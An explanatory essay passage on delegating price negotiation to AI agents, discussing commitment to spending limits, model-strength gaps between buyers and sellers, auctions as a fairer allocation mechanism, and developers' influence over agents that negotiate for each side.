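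An agent can help you commit to a price limit only if it doesn't need your approval to close the deal. The used-car buyer could gain by committing, as Schelling described, to pay no more than $8,100. He could do this by giving the agent that limit and making himself impossible to reach. If he could still approve a higher price, the seller would ask the agent to go back to him.

Any agent can claim to have such a limit, but a marketplace could confirm it to the other side. However, if sellers set limits in the same way, some sales that both owners wanted would fail.

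For a small purchase with a well-known price, letting an AI agent bargain within a spending cap is probably the better choice, since there is little private information for it to miss. A job or a lease involves more terms, and the person will live with them for years, so it makes more sense to let AI research the market and draft the offers while the person decides what to give up.

### When the better model decides

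An agent is most useful to someone who is weak because they lack bargaining skill. We can't tell from the office market how large that benefit is, because nobody in it bargained for themselves. The business students who sold a property to GPT-5 kept 39.7% of the surplus. If an agent as good as GPT-5 had won them half, they would have gained about $200 more on a surplus of $2,000.

An agent can also fill in some missing information by looking up prices, though it still can't tell whether a seller is hiding a failing gearbox. It can improve its user's outside option by writing to thirty sellers instead of three, if it waits for their offers before buying. Many agents in Magentic Marketplace instead bought from the first seller to reply.

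These gains shrink when the other side has a better model. A poor negotiator who sends an agent in her place still loses if the agent negotiates worse than its opponent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets run by AI agents could make inequality worse, and they consider auctions as one way to allocate resources more fairly. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for instance, an agent does best by bidding what the item is worth to its owner, so skill at haggling gives it no advantage.

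Using a weaker model may hurt poorer buyers the most. In the tournament, Bergemann and colleagues found that weaker models did well only on expensive items, where a wide bargaining zone made up for their mistakes. A buyer who can barely afford the seller's lowest price has a narrow zone, so her agent has less room for error.

For a single large purchase, a person can often pay for the same public model that a company uses. A company that negotiates every day and can train its own model is harder to match. Against the stubborn seller, a small model trained for negotiation captured nearly four times as much of the surplus as GPT-5.4 did. If developers sold such models cheaply to consumers, much of the company's advantage would disappear.

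The developer's aims also matter. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. A lawyer normally represents one side of a deal, but in the office market Claude represented both. A customer who sends an agent to negotiate with a shop may therefore want to know who made the shop's agent, and whether the developer lets her own agent push just as hard.
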